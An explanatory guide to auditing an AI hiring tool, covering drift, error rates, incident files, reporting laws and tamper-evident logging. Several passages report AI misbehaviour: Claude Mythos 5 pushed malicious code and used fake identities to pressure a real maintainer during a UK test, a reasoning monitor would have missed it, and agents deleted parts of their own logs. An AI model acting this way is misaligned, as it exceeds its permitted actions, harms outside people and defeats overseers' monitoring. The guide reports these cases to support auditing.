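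The software company could similarly estimate how a shift would affect wrongful rejections, which would be more useful than asking whether 0.14 is a large number. Suppose the tool wrongly rejected 8% of the least experienced applicants in the test, 5% of those with two to five years' experience and 4% of the rest. The overall rate was 5.1% with the test's mix of applicants and would be 5.7% with July's, if the tool is as accurate as before within each experience band. The company can then decide whether an extra six wrongful rejections per 1,000 applicants are acceptable.

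### Drift does not prove harm

The employer may have opened a graduate programme in July, which would explain the extra beginners. If the tool assesses beginners well, the change has harmed nobody. The index also can't distinguish a real change in applicants from a change in how the software measures them. If a new CV reader stopped counting internships as experience, the index would rise even though the same kinds of people were applying.

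Harm can also occur without any drift in the inputs. If the June update made the tool worse at reading foreign diplomas, the index for work experience could stay at zero. Monitoring only the average can also miss drift. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe two shifts in a bank's customers, one raising the predicted risk and the other lowering it, so that the average barely moves.

Drift measures are still useful as an early warning. A bank may have to wait 12 months to learn whether its borrowers repaid, but it can immediately compare this month's applicants with last year's.

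### Nobody learns how rejected applicants would have performed

A bank eventually learns whether the people it lent to repay their loans. Similarly, an employer that screens applicants with an AI tool learns how well the people it hires work, but never how well the rejected applicants would have worked. It can therefore discover some of the tool's wrong acceptances but hardly any of its wrong rejections. If the tool rejected half of all good applicants at random, the people hired might perform just as well as before.

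The true answers needed for monitoring are often late, expensive or unavailable, according to research that Rao and colleagues cite. The employer has several substitutes, but none is complete.

Each quarter, experienced recruiters could reread 300 randomly chosen rejections without seeing the hiring tool's score or the first recruiter's decision. If they consider 15 wrong, the estimated error rate is 5%, and the true rate is probably between 3% and 8%. This rate measures how often experienced recruiters disagree with the rejections, and they may share the tool's biases.

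**Interviews for some rejected applicants.** The employer could interview a random 1% of rejected applicants without telling the interviewers which ones they are. If it hires a few of them, it will learn how they perform. No other method here provides real outcomes, but this one requires about 300 interviews a year, and the results take months to arrive.

Regularly rerunning a fixed set of past applications through the tool catches unannounced model updates and reveals other changes in its recommendations. It doesn't show how the tool treats kinds of applicants who aren't in that set.

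The employer can also count reversals and complaints, though both depend on someone noticing a mistake. An auditor should check which of these figures a company means when it reports "accuracy", because the tool could agree with recruiters 95% of the time and still reject many people who would have done the job well.

### Error rates for groups

An overall error rate can hide a much higher rate for some applicants. Suppose 30 of the 300 rejections that recruiters reread concern people over 55, and the recruiters consider three of these wrong, compared with 12 of the other 270. The error rate is 10% for the older group and 4.4% for everyone else.

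Three cases are too few to confirm what looks like discrimination. The true rate for the older group could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 26%, so the auditor can neither establish a difference nor rule one out. A report that "found no significant difference" would be accurate, but it would mislead readers who took it to mean that the groups' rates were the same.

The company can fix this by sampling more from the smaller group. If recruiters reread 300 rejections of people over 55 and again find 10% wrong, the plausible range narrows to 7% to 14%. The company could instead combine several months of data, if it all comes from the same version of the system.

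Checking many groups also makes false alarms more likely. If the company compares 20 groups each month using a test with a 5% false-alarm rate, it should expect about one false alarm a month even if the tool treats everyone equally. The company can use a stricter limit for each group, or check again with new data before acting.

All of this requires knowing which group each person belongs to. The hiring tool's filter removes applicants' ages, so the logged text may not contain them, and the employer would have to keep them separately. The 2026 amendments make some of this easier by extending the legal basis for certain processing of personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

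### What developers of general-purpose models publish

The hiring tool is built on another company's language model. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* that a provider in this position may lack the technical information it needs to demonstrate compliance before release and during use. The provider may have to rely partly on what the model's developer publishes.

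Some developers publish aggregated information about how people use their models. Rao and colleagues cite a study of ChatGPT use and Anthropic's Clio, a tool for finding patterns across conversations. Aggregation helps protect users' privacy, but it removes detail that an auditor might want.

Clio's developers acknowledge that it can't determine for certain why a user made a request, that its findings may not apply to other AI systems, and that conversations alone don't reveal the full effects on society. For the hiring tool, the more serious limitation is that a breakdown of what people ask a model to do doesn't show how often its answers are wrong.

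OpenAI's 2026 study of replayed conversations comes closer to what an auditor needs because it includes rates of particular kinds of misbehaviour in real use after release. For a complete monitoring record, an auditor would also need to know the threshold OpenAI applied to these rates and what it did about the results.

Developers also monitor for misuse, but the public learns little about how they respond to violations of their terms. Workshop participants told NIST that many organisations don't check whether customers have adapted a model to produce prohibited material, such as images of child sexual abuse. Models that anyone can download are even harder to monitor, because often no single company sees how people use them.

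### Can companies choose measures that make them look good?

One NIST workshop participant asked how anyone could trust internal compliance monitoring "when there are many compliance failures". Participants also raised the streetlight effect, the habit of looking where the data is easiest to get. For example, a software company could fill a monthly report with excellent server uptime and response times but never measure wrongful rejections.

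Even a choice of measure that looks honest can change the conclusion. Du Pisanie and colleagues propose an alternative to the stability index, based on effect sizes, with 0.1 as the limit for a practically significant change. July's applications score about 0.17 on that measure, well over the limit, but 0.14 on the usual index, which counts as only a small change. A company that calculated both could report whichever it preferred.

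A dated monitoring plan makes it harder for a company to choose a flattering measure after seeing the results, if the plan specifies the measure, the bands, the threshold and the group of cases. The auditor can also ask which other measures the company tried and dropped, and can calculate a different one from the log. An unfavourable result is more credible than a favourable one. If the software company's own report shows a 9% reversal rate against a limit of 5%, the auditor has little reason to suspect that the company chose the measure to make itself look good.

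Fixing the measures in advance has two drawbacks. First, measures tend to stop being informative once people aim for them (Goodhart's law). If the employer praised recruiters for reversing at least 2% of rejections, some would reverse a few at random. Second, nobody in February can foresee everything that might go wrong in June. The company should therefore be free to add measures at any time. But when it replaces one, it should record the reason and report both for a few months so that an auditor can see whether the old measure was about to raise an alert.

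## Records of incidents, complaints and corrections

The software company learned from a monthly figure that its hiring tool was treating people with career breaks badly. It will learn of many other problems from recruiters' questions and applicants' complaints, and an auditor will then need to know what the company recorded and how it responded.

### Five kinds of event

Suppose release 1.1 of the tool, which went live on 10 June, includes a new program for reading diplomas. The program mistakes some Polish degrees for school certificates.

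| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | A defect in the system, whether or not it affects anyone | The program misreads Polish degrees |
| Near miss | An event that would have done harm if nobody had stopped it | The tool recommends rejecting a Polish engineer, and a recruiter reverses this before the email goes out |
| Complaint | An expression of dissatisfaction, justified or not | An applicant writes that the rejection makes no sense |
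| Incident | An event in which the system harms someone or breaks a rule | Qualified applicants receive rejection emails |
| Legally reportable incident | An incident that the law obliges an organisation to report to an authority | The rejections amount to unlawful discrimination against workers from another EU country |

Companies define incidents, complaints and corrections differently, so an auditor should ask for the company's definitions and find out who applies them. If a junior employee can close a complaint as "applicant unhappy with result", the company may never open a file on a real incident.

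Near misses, where a recruiter catches the tool's mistake, are worth recording because a tired recruiter will eventually miss the same fault. In the test with planted errors, recruiters caught about 40% of the tool's mistakes. At that rate, there are probably about three wrongful rejections for every two near misses.

### What a usable incident file contains

Someone who was not there should be able to follow the file without interviewing anybody. For the diploma fault, it might contain:

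- **Timeline:** release on 10 June; first complaint on 2 July; a recruiter's support ticket on 7 July; an engineer connects the two on 14 July; the company restores the old diploma program on 16 July.
- **Preserved logs and configuration:** the log entries from 10 June to 16 July, both versions of the diploma program, and the settings in force.
- **People affected:** about 3,900 people applied in those 36 days, 120 of them with Polish degrees. The tool wrongly recommended rejecting 50. Recruiters reversed 20 of these recommendations, and the other 30 people received rejection emails.
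- **Cause:** the new program, and a retest that included hardly any Polish degrees.
- **Correction:** the old program is back, and the employer has reconsidered the 30 applications.
- **Proof that the correction worked:** the results of new tests, with dates.

The auditor should look most closely at the twelve days between the first complaint and the engineer's discovery, because a company may take far too long to understand a fault even if it then fixes it within two days.

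The number of people affected has to come from the logs rather than complaints, because only one of the 30 affected applicants complained.

To test the cause, the company can rerun the 50 applications with the old diploma program and everything else unchanged. If the scores rise above the threshold, the new program was responsible. A closed ticket doesn't prove that the correction worked, so the company should also run all 120 applications through the corrected tool, repeat the test on 5,000 past applications to look for side effects, and watch the reversal rate for Polish degrees over the next two months.

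Evidence about a fault often comes from a different stage of a system's life than the one where the fault appeared. The diploma fault, for example, appeared in July, but the explanation is in the June retest. In *FALC*, Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026) catalogue the traces of AI systems that criminal investigators can use, including test results, monitoring data, user feedback and version history. They advise investigators to search every stage of a system's life, whichever stage the suspected offence took place in.

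### Who must report what, and when

Four laws set reporting duties for AI incidents. New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027.

| Law | Trigger | Ordinary deadline | Recipient | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | "Serious incident" involving a high-risk system | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Market surveillance authority of the country where it happened | The article requires no publication |
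| California, SB 53 | "Critical safety incident" involving a frontier model | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services | Yearly report with anonymised, combined data, from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | "Critical safety incident" involving a frontier model | 72 hours | An office within the Department of Financial Services | Annual report by that office |
| Illinois, SB 315 | "Critical safety incident" involving a frontier model | 72 hours after learning facts that support a reasonable belief | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the attorney general | Yearly report with anonymised, combined data, from 2029 |

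California and Illinois also require developers to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

The EU AI Act's *Article 73* makes providers responsible for reporting serious incidents. These are incidents that directly or indirectly lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Discrimination in hiring could count as such a breach. The start date is unclear, as it is for Article 72, but the software company probably has no duty to report before 2 December 2027.

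Once the duty applies, the deadline depends on when the company became aware of the incident. The report is due by 17 July if the complaint of 2 July made the company aware, or by 29 July if it first became aware through the engineer's discovery. An auditor can check the deadline only against a timeline that records who knew what on each date.

Article 73 also bars a provider, before it informs the authorities, from carrying out an investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. The company should save a copy of the faulty version before anyone changes it. The European Commission has published draft guidance with practical examples and a reporting template. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the guidance also covers overlaps with reporting duties under other EU laws.

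The American laws cover much rarer events. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* sets out four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), and this results in death or injury
- a "catastrophic risk" materialises and does harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
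- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The Illinois law, which also requires outside audits, applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Wrongful rejections by a hiring tool would not meet these definitions, however many there were.

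Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act's reporting duty covered an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the model-sharing company Hugging Face, but may not cover future ones. The European Commission can also question companies itself. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November 2026 it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

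### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

Cruise had to report the crash to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Its first two written reports described the collision but left out the dragging, which the taxi's cameras had recorded. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging or the attempt to pull over before the company met regulators on 3 October, according to Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate.

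Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise staff had meant to rely on the video to disclose the dragging. They played it in meetings over a poor internet connection, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said the footage it saw ended at the first stop, but Cruise disputed this. The department received the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

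In 2024, Cruise paid $112,500 to settle with the California Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million to settle with NHTSA. It also admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. Losing its permits probably hurt the company more, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

A regulator with only the written reports had no obvious reason for suspicion, because a report can be accurate up to the point where it ends and still omit what happened next. An auditor should therefore compare an incident report with the original recording, and keep watching past the point where the report ends.

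### Claude Mythos 5 in a British government test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had an incident in July 2026 during a test of how well AI agents could solve a hacking exercise on a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

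AISI had kept transcripts of the runs, including the models' written reasoning, so investigators could examine several explanations.

| Possible explanation | What the evidence showed |
|---|---|
| The agent broke out of its secure environment | Ruled out. AISI had allowed internet access, and no agent tried to break out |
| The exercise was impossible as set | Not sufficient. Faulty instructions made some runs look unsolvable, but an agent also misbehaved in runs with the right instructions |
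| The model had too little evidence that its target was a real person | Unlikely to be sufficient, judging by replays |
| Training had rewarded finishing tasks over weighing evidence | Open. AISI lacked detailed information about the training |

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran the replays reported in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. During a long task, software periodically condenses the model's history into a summary, and the model continues from that summary. The investigators took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code. This summary described real people in terms such as "persona", so they first reworded it neutrally. They then added up to 16 facts indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider and that the internet was real.

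For each version, the investigators either let the model continue the task, with another AI system simulating replies from the internet, or asked it directly about the attack. With about four facts added, Mythos 5 said more often than not that attacking would be harmful and outside the exercise. But with all 16 facts added, it still continued the attack in all 25 replays. When the investigators also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued the attack in 3 of 25 replays.

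The extra facts changed the model's answers but not its behavior, so an auditor who had only interviewed the model would have been falsely reassured. An explicit instruction did mostly change its behavior.

Replays have limits as evidence. A model may detect that the replies are simulated, and the investigators left GPT-6 Astra out of their main replay results for that reason. Six of seven models showed the gap between answers and conduct when asked whether the attack would harm a real person, but only three clearly did when asked whether the maintainer was real. All the replays concern hacking exercises, so they cannot establish how often the model would misbehave elsewhere.

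Anthropic had already corrected its account of similar incidents in its own tests. In July it attributed three of them mainly to operational failures, because the models' reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. After replays and further analysis, it concluded that the reasoning was biased and that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on the model's own statements.

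### Why a low incident count is weak evidence

The number of reported incidents is a product of four things:

reported incidents = uses × incidents per use × share noticed × share reported

Suppose one employer reports 8 incidents in 40,000 applications and another reports 2 in 4,000. The second employer reports fewer incidents but has a higher reported rate, 5 per 10,000 applications compared with 2. If the first employer notices a tenth of its incidents, the second notices half, and both report everything they notice, then the second employer's true rate is lower, 10 per 10,000 compared with 20.

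A count of zero is also uncertain. If an employer notices no incidents in a year, the underlying rate could still plausibly be as high as three noticed incidents a year, by a standard statistical rule. If staff notice only one incident in ten, the actual rate could be as high as about 30 a year.

The share of incidents that anyone notices can be very low. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models had broken into did not know until the company contacted them, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but the search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. The company discovered a fourth incident, by then seven months old, only because it was assembling transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator. It then widened the search to about 481 million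 transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

Automated monitors can miss incidents when they rely on a model's reasoning. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads models' reasoning after the event and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident in that group, because the reasoning led the monitor to classify the target as simulated.

Willingness to report also varies, and the Cruise case shows that a company can know about an incident without reporting it fully. Near-miss records give an auditor some idea of this willingness. A company that records many near misses and few incidents may well have good safeguards, but one that records neither is probably not writing things down. Similarly, a jump in recorded incidents after the employer adds a "report a problem" button may be a good sign, since it may mean that people are reporting more of the problems they see.

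### Looking for incidents that nobody reported

An auditor can search for missing incidents by comparing sources that fail in different ways.

- Complaints come from people who noticed that something was wrong. Rejected applicants seldom know why they were rejected, so most never complain.
- In support tickets, staff tend to describe an incident as a technical nuisance, such as "diploma field blank again". A search for the word "incident" will not find these tickets.
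- Logs include events that nobody remarked on, such as a run of reversals for the same reason, or a rejection email that went out before the review.
- Outside databases, press reports and online reviews may include cases that the company never recorded.

The auditor matches every item to the company's list of incidents, by application number where possible. For each item without a match, someone at the company should be able to explain who decided that it was not an incident, and why. Sorting the unmatched items by date also helps, since a cluster just after 10 June would suggest that the update was the cause. If five employers have each reported one odd rejection to the software company, its tickets may reveal a pattern that no single employer could see.

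The overlap between two sources even gives a rough estimate of what both have missed. Suppose the auditor finds 20 wrongful rejections through complaints and tickets, and 30 through the logs, with 6 on both lists. The log search found 6 of the 20 known from elsewhere, or 30%. If it found 30% of all wrongful rejections, there were about 100:

estimated total = 20 × 30 ÷ 6 = 100

The two lists together contain 44 different cases, so about 56 are missing. The method assumes that being on one list does not make a case more likely to be on the other. But glaring mistakes tend to produce both a complaint and a trace in the log, which increases the overlap between the lists and makes the estimate too low. The estimate is also very imprecise because only 6 cases appear on both lists.

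Past records can be searched in bulk when a new kind of incident is discovered. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that, after July, AISI scanned about 40,000 old test transcripts for similar behaviour.

Outside databases are better for finding leads than for establishing facts. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, lists the AISI incident as starting on 26 July, while AISI's report gives 25 July. A one-day difference matters little here, but for the hiring tool it could place an incident before the June update when it happened after, or vice versa.

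## Showing that the records are complete and unaltered

An auditor searching for unreported incidents gets most of the logs and tickets from the companies under audit. The auditor therefore needs evidence that nobody has changed these records and that none are missing.

### Four separate properties

A record has authentic origin if it comes from the person or machine named as its source. It has integrity if nobody has altered it since its creation. A set of records is complete if none are missing. A record is true if the event happened as recorded. The job-application tool's records can lack any one of these four properties and still have the other three.

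| What fails | Example | Why the other three hold |
|---|---|---|
| Authentic origin | The software company loses July's log, rebuilds it from emails and presents it as the server's own | Every decision is there, the details are right, and nobody has edited the file since |
| Integrity | The server's clock ran an hour fast in May, and an administrator later overwrites the times with the right ones | The entries came from the server, none are missing, and the times are now correct |
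| Completeness | One of three servers stops sending log entries for six weeks | The entries that did arrive are genuine, unaltered and correct |
| Truth | Recruiter 7 lets a colleague use the account, so the log names the wrong reviewer | The software wrote the entry, nobody changed it, and none are missing |

Cryptography mostly helps show who created a record and whether it has been altered. A digital signature, for example, is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. Auditors need evidence from outside the log to establish that the records are complete and true.

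### How a hash chain works

The hashes that auditors use to compare model files can also protect a log, with one hash, or fingerprint, for each entry. In a hash chain, the logging program calculates each fingerprint from the entry and the previous fingerprint:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

Here H is the hash function and h(i) is the fingerprint of entry i. The chain starts from a fixed value, h(0).

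In a toy version that can be worked out by hand, the fingerprint starts at 100. Each entry's fingerprint is the last three digits of the previous fingerprint times 7 plus the applicant's score. Suppose somebody later changes the second score from 54 to 45, so that the rejection looks less close to the threshold of 60.

| Entry | Score | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint recalculated after the change |
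|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 7 × 100 + 71 = **771** | **771** |
| 2 | 54, changed to 45 | 7 × 771 + 54 = 5,**451** | 7 × 771 + 45 = 5,**442** |
| 3 | 66 | 7 × 451 + 66 = 3,**223** | 7 × 442 + 66 = 3,**160** |

The auditor recalculates the second fingerprint and gets 442, but the log still contains 451, which exposes the change. If the forger replaces 451 with 442, the mismatch moves to the third entry, where the auditor gets 160 and the log contains 223.

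A forger could still change two scores in the toy version without being detected. Raising the first score by 1 and lowering the second by 7 changes the first fingerprint but leaves the second at 451, so the chain still ends in 223. A real hash function such as SHA-256 covers the whole entry, produces a fingerprint of up to 78 digits, and is designed so that nobody can find two entries with the same fingerprint.

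### Why an outsider must hold the latest fingerprint

A forger who controls the whole log can recalculate every fingerprint after the altered entry. The chain then ends at 160, and every link matches. Deleting the newest entries is even easier. Without the third entry, the chain ends at 451, which is the correct fingerprint for the second entry.

Only someone who already has the number 223 can detect either change. The software company could email the latest fingerprint to the employer every evening without revealing anything about the applicants.

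In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tampered with a log of 10,000 simulated actions by AI agents. At each of ten positions, they edited, deleted or reordered entries, or made a "fork", a second version of the log to show someone else. A hash chain alone exposed edits and deletions at nine positions but missed them at the last entry, because no later entry contains its hash. It exposed none of the forks. When the researchers also grouped the entries into batches and recorded each batch's hash on a public blockchain, they detected all the tampering.

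An outsider's copy protects only the entries that existed when the company sent it. A company that sends a fingerprint every evening can still rewrite that day's entries in the afternoon.

### Merkle trees

To check one rejection in a hash chain, an auditor needs all the entries between it and the next fingerprint that an outsider holds. A Merkle tree makes this check much shorter. The program calculates a fingerprint for each of 40,000 entries, combines the fingerprints in pairs to get 20,000 new ones, combines those to get 10,000, and continues until only one is left. The company gives this last fingerprint, the root, to an outsider.

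To prove that an entry is in the tree, the company gives the auditor the entry and, for each level, the fingerprint that the program paired it with. The auditor combines them in order and checks that the result matches the root. A tree of 40,000 fingerprints needs at most 16 rounds of pairing, because 2^16 is 65,536, so a proof contains at most 16 fingerprints, or 512 bytes with SHA-256. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work in which a proof for a log of 80 million events takes about 3 kilobytes.

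A rejected applicant could use such a proof to check that the log contains their own entry, without seeing anyone else's. However, *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) points out that fingerprints don't hide data that is easy to guess. If an entry contained only a score, somebody could calculate the fingerprint of every score from 0 to 100 and see which one matched. The company can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry.

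### What other safeguards assume

| Safeguard | How it works | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted timestamp | An outside service signs a fingerprint together with the current time | The service's clock is right and its key is secure |
| Write-once storage | The storage blocks changes and deletions for a fixed period | Nobody can switch off the block, and entries arrive unaltered |
| Separation of duties | Different people run the tool and keep its log | They do not collude, and no administrator can do both jobs |
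| Hardware attestation | A chip measures the software that is running and signs the result | The chip and its key are secure, and the approved software logs everything it should |

A timestamp proves only that a record existed by a certain time. If the software company obtained one for its monitoring plan on 20 February, it could not have written the plan in August to fit the results. But a timestamp on a log entry doesn't show when the recruiter made the decision.

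Hardware attestation is the only safeguard in the table that checks the logging program itself. It could let an auditor confirm that the server runs a published version that sends every recommendation through the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave attestation for future work, and warn that an attacker might steal the chip's key or bypass the measured software.

The right combination of methods depends on which parties distrust each other. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain with write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. Two organisations that agree on an auditor in advance may do better with a timestamp service or a shared log. The researchers see a case for a public blockchain when the parties have not agreed on a neutral party. Even then, someone has to store the records as well as their fingerprints, because a lost entry can't be restored from its fingerprint.

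### How auditors look for missing entries

Financial auditors test records for occurrence, meaning that the recorded events happened, and completeness, meaning that every event has a record. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) applies both tests to AI. An auditor can test occurrence by picking entries from the log and looking for evidence of the events, but has to start from evidence outside the log to test completeness.

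Sequence numbers are the quickest check. If the employer's careers website numbers applications as they arrive, a jump from A-11203 to A-11205 means that an entry is missing. But if the logging program assigns the numbers as it writes entries, a lost entry never gets a number and leaves no gap. There is also no gap if the newest entries are missing or if some applications bypass the website.

Independent counts can reveal these losses. The careers website counts applications, the language model's supplier bills for requests, and network equipment counts connections between the employer and the tool. Staeves and colleagues note that usage and billing records may be the only evidence available when investigators can't access the model.

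The auditor can also check that known cases appear in the log, for instance by collecting rejection emails from applicants and looking up each decision. If 4% of decisions are missing at random, a random sample of 75 decisions has about a 95% chance of including at least one missing decision. A sample of complainants would be less representative, but might reveal whether somebody had removed awkward cases.

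A log entry can be present but contain too little detail to be useful. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that records that a database query took place but not what was asked or returned, and it measures such gaps separately from missing entries.

### A reconciliation that finds 1,600 missing decisions

At the end of the hiring tool's first year, the careers website lists 40,000 applications and the log contains 38,800 recommendations. The auditor matches application numbers between the two instead of relying on the difference in totals, which suggests that 1,200 recommendations are missing.

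| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Recommendations in the log | 38,800 |
| Minus repeats, where the software scored an application twice after a delay | −350 |
| Minus fictitious applications from the test of the recruiters | −50 |
| Real applications with a recommendation in the log | 38,400 |
| Applications on the careers website | 40,000 |
| **Missing from the log** | **1,600 (4%)** |

The simple subtraction missed a quarter of the problem because the extra entries hid some of the gaps.

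Next, the auditor asks whether the tool ever processed the missing applications. The supplier billed for 40,350 requests, one for each application and each repeat, so the tool probably scored all 1,600 and the loss happened afterwards.

Sorting the 1,600 missing applications by date reveals two problems. Between 1 October and 12 November, 1,570 of them arrived, about as many as one of the tool's three servers would handle in that period, so one server had probably stopped sending entries to the log. The other 30 are scattered over the spring and summer, and 22 of them belong to applicants who complained. Few applicants complain, so a random fault would hardly ever produce that pattern. The auditor should investigate these 30 first, although they are under 2% of the missing applications.

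### Estimating losses without an outside count

If no list of all applications exists, the auditor can use the overlap between incomplete logs to estimate how many applications are missing, as in the search for unreported incidents. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested this method by replaying recorded sessions of AI agents while repeatedly shutting down the programs that forwarded their logs. On average, 6.8% of the agents' actions were in no log.

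The test combined two kinds of log with a third source, the state of the files and databases after each run. The 95% range for the number of actions contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs. This excludes another 23 planned runs, mostly because of timing faults, and counting them as failures gives 269 of 300. With the two logs alone, the range contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs, because the same outages affected both.

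The method can also fail without warning. In a simulation, Theodoro made losses 20% more common among actions that the third source could not record. The range then contained the true number only 19% of the time. An auditor therefore has to study how each log could lose entries before relying on the estimate.

### Digital forensics

Forensic investigators look for traces that a system leaves outside its official log. The server that stopped sending entries may still have them on its disk. If a September backup contains the 30 scattered entries, a person or program deleted them after that backup was made, and the operating system's records may show which account was used.

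Staeves and colleagues sorted such questions by whether current methods can answer them. Established methods can help show who was accountable, when abnormal behaviour began, which actions an AI system took and whether someone replaced the model during deployment. Investigators need new methods to work out what a model was built to do, or to link an AI system's action to a particular user's input. The researchers therefore recommend starting with ordinary documents and version histories, and usually examining the model last.

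They tested their catalogue on the US investigation of a fatal 2018 crash involving an Uber automated test car. Of the 30 pieces of evidence related to the AI system mentioned in the public file, more than half were policies and procedures, such as the rules on drivers' phones and fatigue.

*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) examined the traces that OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant, leaves on a computer's disk. These include the model's written reasoning, which ordinary software doesn't produce.

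### Cryptography cannot show that an event was recorded

Suppose an AI agent's log contains two emails, both with a manager's approval. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may also have sent a third without approval and never logged it. The log, its signatures and its hash chain would be identical in both cases, so checking the log can't show which one happened. Zhao and colleagues prove a general version of this in their paper on auditable claims. One authenticated violation is enough to disprove a claim that every action followed the rules, but supporting the claim requires evidence that would reveal an unlogged violation, such as the records of a mail server that the agent's operators don't control.

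In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when logging software writes false records. They modified the software that runs a programming agent so that its records omitted one of the model's replies in 14 runs and included an invented sentence in another 14. All 28 records passed the software's own hash-chain check.

Some records are incomplete even though no one has tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used program for running coding agents, rejects certain replies from the model without recording either the reply or the rejection. This happened in 19 of 28 runs with one model.

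Comparing each record with a separate log of the traffic to and from the model detects alterations much better than reading the records carefully. In one set of runs, the comparison exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. The best AI reader in the study recognised 49% of altered records and wrongly flagged 5% of clean ones, while human readers recognised 37% and wrongly flagged 10%.

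The second log still can't show everything. It would contain recruiter 7's confirmation, for instance, but not who was sitting at the keyboard.

### Should auditors demand tamper-evident logs now?

The main argument for demanding them now is that nobody can add the protection afterwards. If the software company starts a hash chain in August, the chain can't show whether anyone altered June's entries in July. Theodoro also cites experiments in which AI agents deleted parts of their own logs, sometimes without being asked.

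The methods are well established. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) traces Merkle trees to 1988 and their use in timestamping to the early 1990s. Public logs built on Merkle trees now cover billions of certificates that identify websites.

They also need little computing time, storage or money. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, and estimated that recording the fingerprints of 100,000 events on a low-cost blockchain would cost $2.30. The hiring tool writes about 80,000 entries a year, one for each recommendation and one for each review. At those rates, a year of entries would need about four seconds of computing time, 41 megabytes of storage and less than $2. These figures come from a prototype and exclude the cost of staff to manage the keys and investigate alarms.

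The case for ordinary controls is that most missing records probably result from faults rather than forgery. Access restrictions, backups and a monthly count deal with many of those faults, and Article 12 of the AI Act does not prescribe cryptography. Some tamper-evident systems also lose records. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) presents Nitro, a system that lost almost nothing under heavy load, while other logging systems lost 31% to 98% of their entries.

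A company can avoid such losses by saving each record before it releases the decision, but this is slow. In Beshane's prototype, waiting until each record was safely on disk cut the rate from 27,193 requests per second to about 242.

In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested a system that refuses to answer if it can't save the record. In 70 runs with 13 kinds of fault, such as database crashes and full disks, every decision that reached a client had a record. When Shaw let the database confirm records before they were on disk, crashes lost seven decisions over five runs, and every hash chain still verified. With the safer setting, the system handled a median of 58.5 decisions per second for one customer on a laptop. That would be too slow for some large services, but it would process the hiring tool's 40,000 applications in under 12 minutes.

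Cost is therefore a weak objection for a tool of this size, but a hash chain would not have solved most of the employer's problem. It would have missed the 1,570 entries that never reached the log, which the careers website's count revealed. A fingerprint lodged every evening would have shown that the other 30 had been deleted, even if somebody had recalculated the whole chain. If the employer can have only the count or the hash chain, it should choose the count.

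## How long records are kept and who may see them

An auditor cannot use even a complete and unaltered log if the company has already deleted it. Companies routinely delete logs, partly to save storage and partly because privacy law limits how long they may keep personal data. Auditors may also be unable to see records that still exist, because another company holds them or because they contain trade secrets.

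### Minimum periods in law

| Record | Who must keep it | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| Automatically generated logs of a high-risk system | Provider and deployer, each for the logs under its control | Six months (AI Act, Articles 19 and 26) |
| Technical documentation, including test reports and the monitoring plan | Provider | Ten years after the system goes on the market or into service (AI Act, Article 18) |
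| Data from automated decisions in hiring | Employers in California | Four years (state employment-discrimination rules) |

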